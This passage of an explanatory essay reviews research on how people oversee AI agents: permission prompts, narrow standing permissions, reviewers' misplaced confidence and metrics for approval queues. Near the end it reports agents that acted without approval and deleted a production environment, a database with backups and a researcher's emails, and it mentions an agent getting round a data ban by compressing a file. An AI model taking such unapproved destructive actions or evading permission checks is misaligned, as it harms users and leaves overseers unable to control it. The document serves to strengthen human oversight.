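The experiment has several limits. Participants spent about 11 minutes on a simulation in which they couldn't lose money or data. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the initial random assignment. Among the 94 participants from the initial sample, only 16 of whom had set rules, the gap between the rules group and people who reviewed everything was slightly larger, at 25 points. The groups differed in more than who wrote the rules, so the experiment compares whole designs and can't isolate the effect of that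 one difference.

The automatic reviewer also had an easy test. It referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a model wrongly lets one through.

Even a firm rule protects the user only if the software recognises the actions the rule covers. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort tools into categories by their descriptions. In a separate simulation, a "never" rule, which lets a person refuse an action in advance, failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

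### Narrower standing permissions

A rule that covers all deletions or all messages may be too broad for a firm yes or no. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) proposes narrower permissions. Suppose an agent needs to search the sales folder for a price list. Agent software often offers "allow once" or "always allow" for the whole search tool, and "always allow" would also let the agent search the engineer's private files next week. The paper's program, ConLeash, lets her permit searches in the sales folder only.

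ConLeash describes each use of a tool by the source, destination and sensitivity of the data and by the effect of the action. The action runs without a request only if all four are within limits the user has already accepted. Otherwise the user gets a request with several possible limits to choose from. The user can also set bans that no later permission overrides, such as a ban on sending files from outside the project to outsiders. ConLeash tracks private data through intermediate steps, so an agent can't get around the ban by compressing a file before emailing it.

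Narrow limits make it safer to stop reading individual requests. Suppose one search in 200 would expose a private file, reading the requests would catch half of these cases, and each exposure takes 300 minutes to deal with. Reading a request then saves an average of 0.005 × 0.5 × 300 = 0.75 minutes, or 45 seconds, well over the ten seconds it takes. If the agent can search only the sales folder, and only one search in 10,000 there would expose a private file, reading saves less than a second per request, and a standing permission is the better choice.

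On 984 test sequences, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless actions through and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded the user's permission. In 50 real agent sessions with 1,435 actions, it detected 278 of the 291 that crossed a limit and missed 13, or about one for every four sessions. Sessions averaged about 29 actions and six crossings, so a user might answer roughly six requests per session instead of 29.

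In a study, 16 people tried both ConLeash and ordinary prompts. They granted narrow standing permissions with ConLeash 3.5 times as often as they granted broad ones with the ordinary prompts. Fifteen preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. All 16 trusted it more than letting a model decide for them. This is encouraging evidence that people will use narrow rules, but it doesn't show that they set the limits in the right places.

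### Feeling in control

Yan's participants reported feeling highly in control in all three groups, although those with their own rules blocked far fewer excessive actions. Other researchers have found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy when people review an agent's finished work.

For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more it had a fault that the supplied tests caught, and in the other two it had a fault that the tests missed. The researchers told participants beforehand that the tests covered only basic functions.

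Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was nearly as high when they failed to fix the fault as when they fixed it.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the code were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught the fault and 3.49 when they missed it. They also spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught it, compared with 5.8 on the others. A reviewer may therefore learn more by asking herself what she has checked than by asking how sure she feels.

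An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Better explanations of an agent's work don't necessarily keep the reviewer in control. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 people each, of how people check an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, participants had the agent's ordinary record of its steps, and they and the agent together got the wrong result in 16 of 31 attempts. One participant read in the record that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

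In the second study, participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained their decision by saying the agent had approached the task reasonably.

The third study gave twelve participants a new interface that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers do not consider meaningful. When they missed an error, their confidence in the agent's answer was 0.85 standard deviations higher than with the old display. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy, but a company can't assume that reviewers who decide faster and feel surer make better decisions.

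Experienced developers take shortcuts too. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them, 12 from the large technology company where the researchers work, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Relying on the tests saves time when they are good, but it would have missed every hidden fault in the programming experiment.

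### From approving to interrupting

Dhanorkar and colleagues also found that, besides answering an agent's requests, developers oversee it by setting limits before it starts, planning the work with it, watching it as it runs and reviewing the result.

Usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026 suggest that experienced Claude Code users rely less on approving each action. New users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the difference in interruptions as small. The comparison may partly reflect which people keep using the product.

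Interrupting an agent can give a person control, since she can redirect it without waiting for it to ask. But she has to notice the problem herself, whereas a permission request at least shows her the action before it happens. Interrupting works best for slow, reversible work, such as a long edit to a program. If an agent can delete a folder in one second, she has no time to step in.

Reviewers may intervene less because an agent needs less help, not because they are neglecting its work. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the staff's most difficult tasks doubled over the same months. That improvement may explain the drop, but staff could also have missed more of Claude's mistakes, and the number of interventions doesn't show which explanation is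 right.

### Measuring a schedule

A company that changes how requests reach its engineers needs to know whether the engineers still catch bad ones. The most direct measure is the share of planted errors they catch, but that depends heavily on which errors are planted. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the hidden fault in 8% of attempts at one task and 75% at another. A company could seem to double its engineers' vigilance just by planting easier errors. It should keep the mix of errors constant and, as in the trial proposed earlier, plant harmless requests too. Engineers who see the answer right after each planted error may also be more alert for the next one than they are on an ordinary day.

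The age of a queue is how long its requests have been waiting. The age of the oldest request in each urgency class is more useful than the average age, which can hide one old, urgent request among many new ones. A short queue can mean that the engineer approves everything at once, or that time limits remove requests she never reads. Suppose she answers six of ten requests within 10 minutes and the other four expire after four hours. If the company counts only answered requests, the longest recorded wait will be at most 10 minutes.

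Time per decision is easy to misread. Yan's participants who reviewed every action took about 8 seconds for each and still blocked 60% of the excessive actions, while the programmers who missed hidden faults spent almost six minutes per task. A long time may also mean that the engineer stepped away and left the window open. A better measure is how her time compares with her usual time for the same kind of request.

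On-screen activity is a poor sign of whether a reviewer is paying attention. Participants who caught a hidden fault spent 62% of the task without typing, probably because they were reading and thinking, while those who missed it spent 43%. Software that treats typing as a sign of attention would rate those who missed the fault as more attentive. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish the two groups.

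The refusal rate depends on the agent as well as the reviewer. If 5% of an agent's requests are bad and the reviewer refuses 60% of those and no others, she refuses 3% of all requests. If a better agent makes only 1% bad requests, her rate falls to 0.6% even though she is just as careful. A higher rate isn't always better, since it may include many needless refusals. A sudden fall is a warning sign mainly when the agent and its tasks have stayed the same.

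Finally, the company should count how many decisions a fallback made without the engineer. The total isn't enough by itself, because ten default chart colours matter less than one deletion. The company should separate cases in which the agent went ahead from those in which it waited or gave up, and list each irreversible action. The share of decisions made by fallbacks can look low because the time limits are very long, or because the engineer hurries to click before they expire. The company should also count decisions by standing rules and classifiers separately, or it may mistake a move to automatic review for quicker answers.

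These measures can make a bad schedule look good when taken one at a time. Suppose that after a change, the oldest request is 20 minutes old instead of three hours and requests no longer expire, but time per decision has fallen from 40 seconds to 6 and engineers catch 25% of planted errors instead of 60%. The first two measures have improved because engineers are reading less.

### When the agent does not ask

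All of this assumes that the agent asks when it should. Li and colleagues cite cases from 2026 in which agents acted without approval and deleted a production environment, a company's database with all its backups, and a researcher's emails.

An instruction such as "ask before deleting anything" is not enough, because the agent may ignore, misinterpret or lose track of it during a long session. Something outside the agent has to enforce the limit. If the agent's database account can read and copy records but not delete them, the agent has to go through the engineer, or a program that checks for her approval, to delete anything.

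A company can look for gaps by comparing the actions its systems have logged with the approvals on record. If an agent deleted a folder and no approval or standing rule covered the deletion, the agent bypassed the reviewer. The queue would not show this, because the request never entered it.
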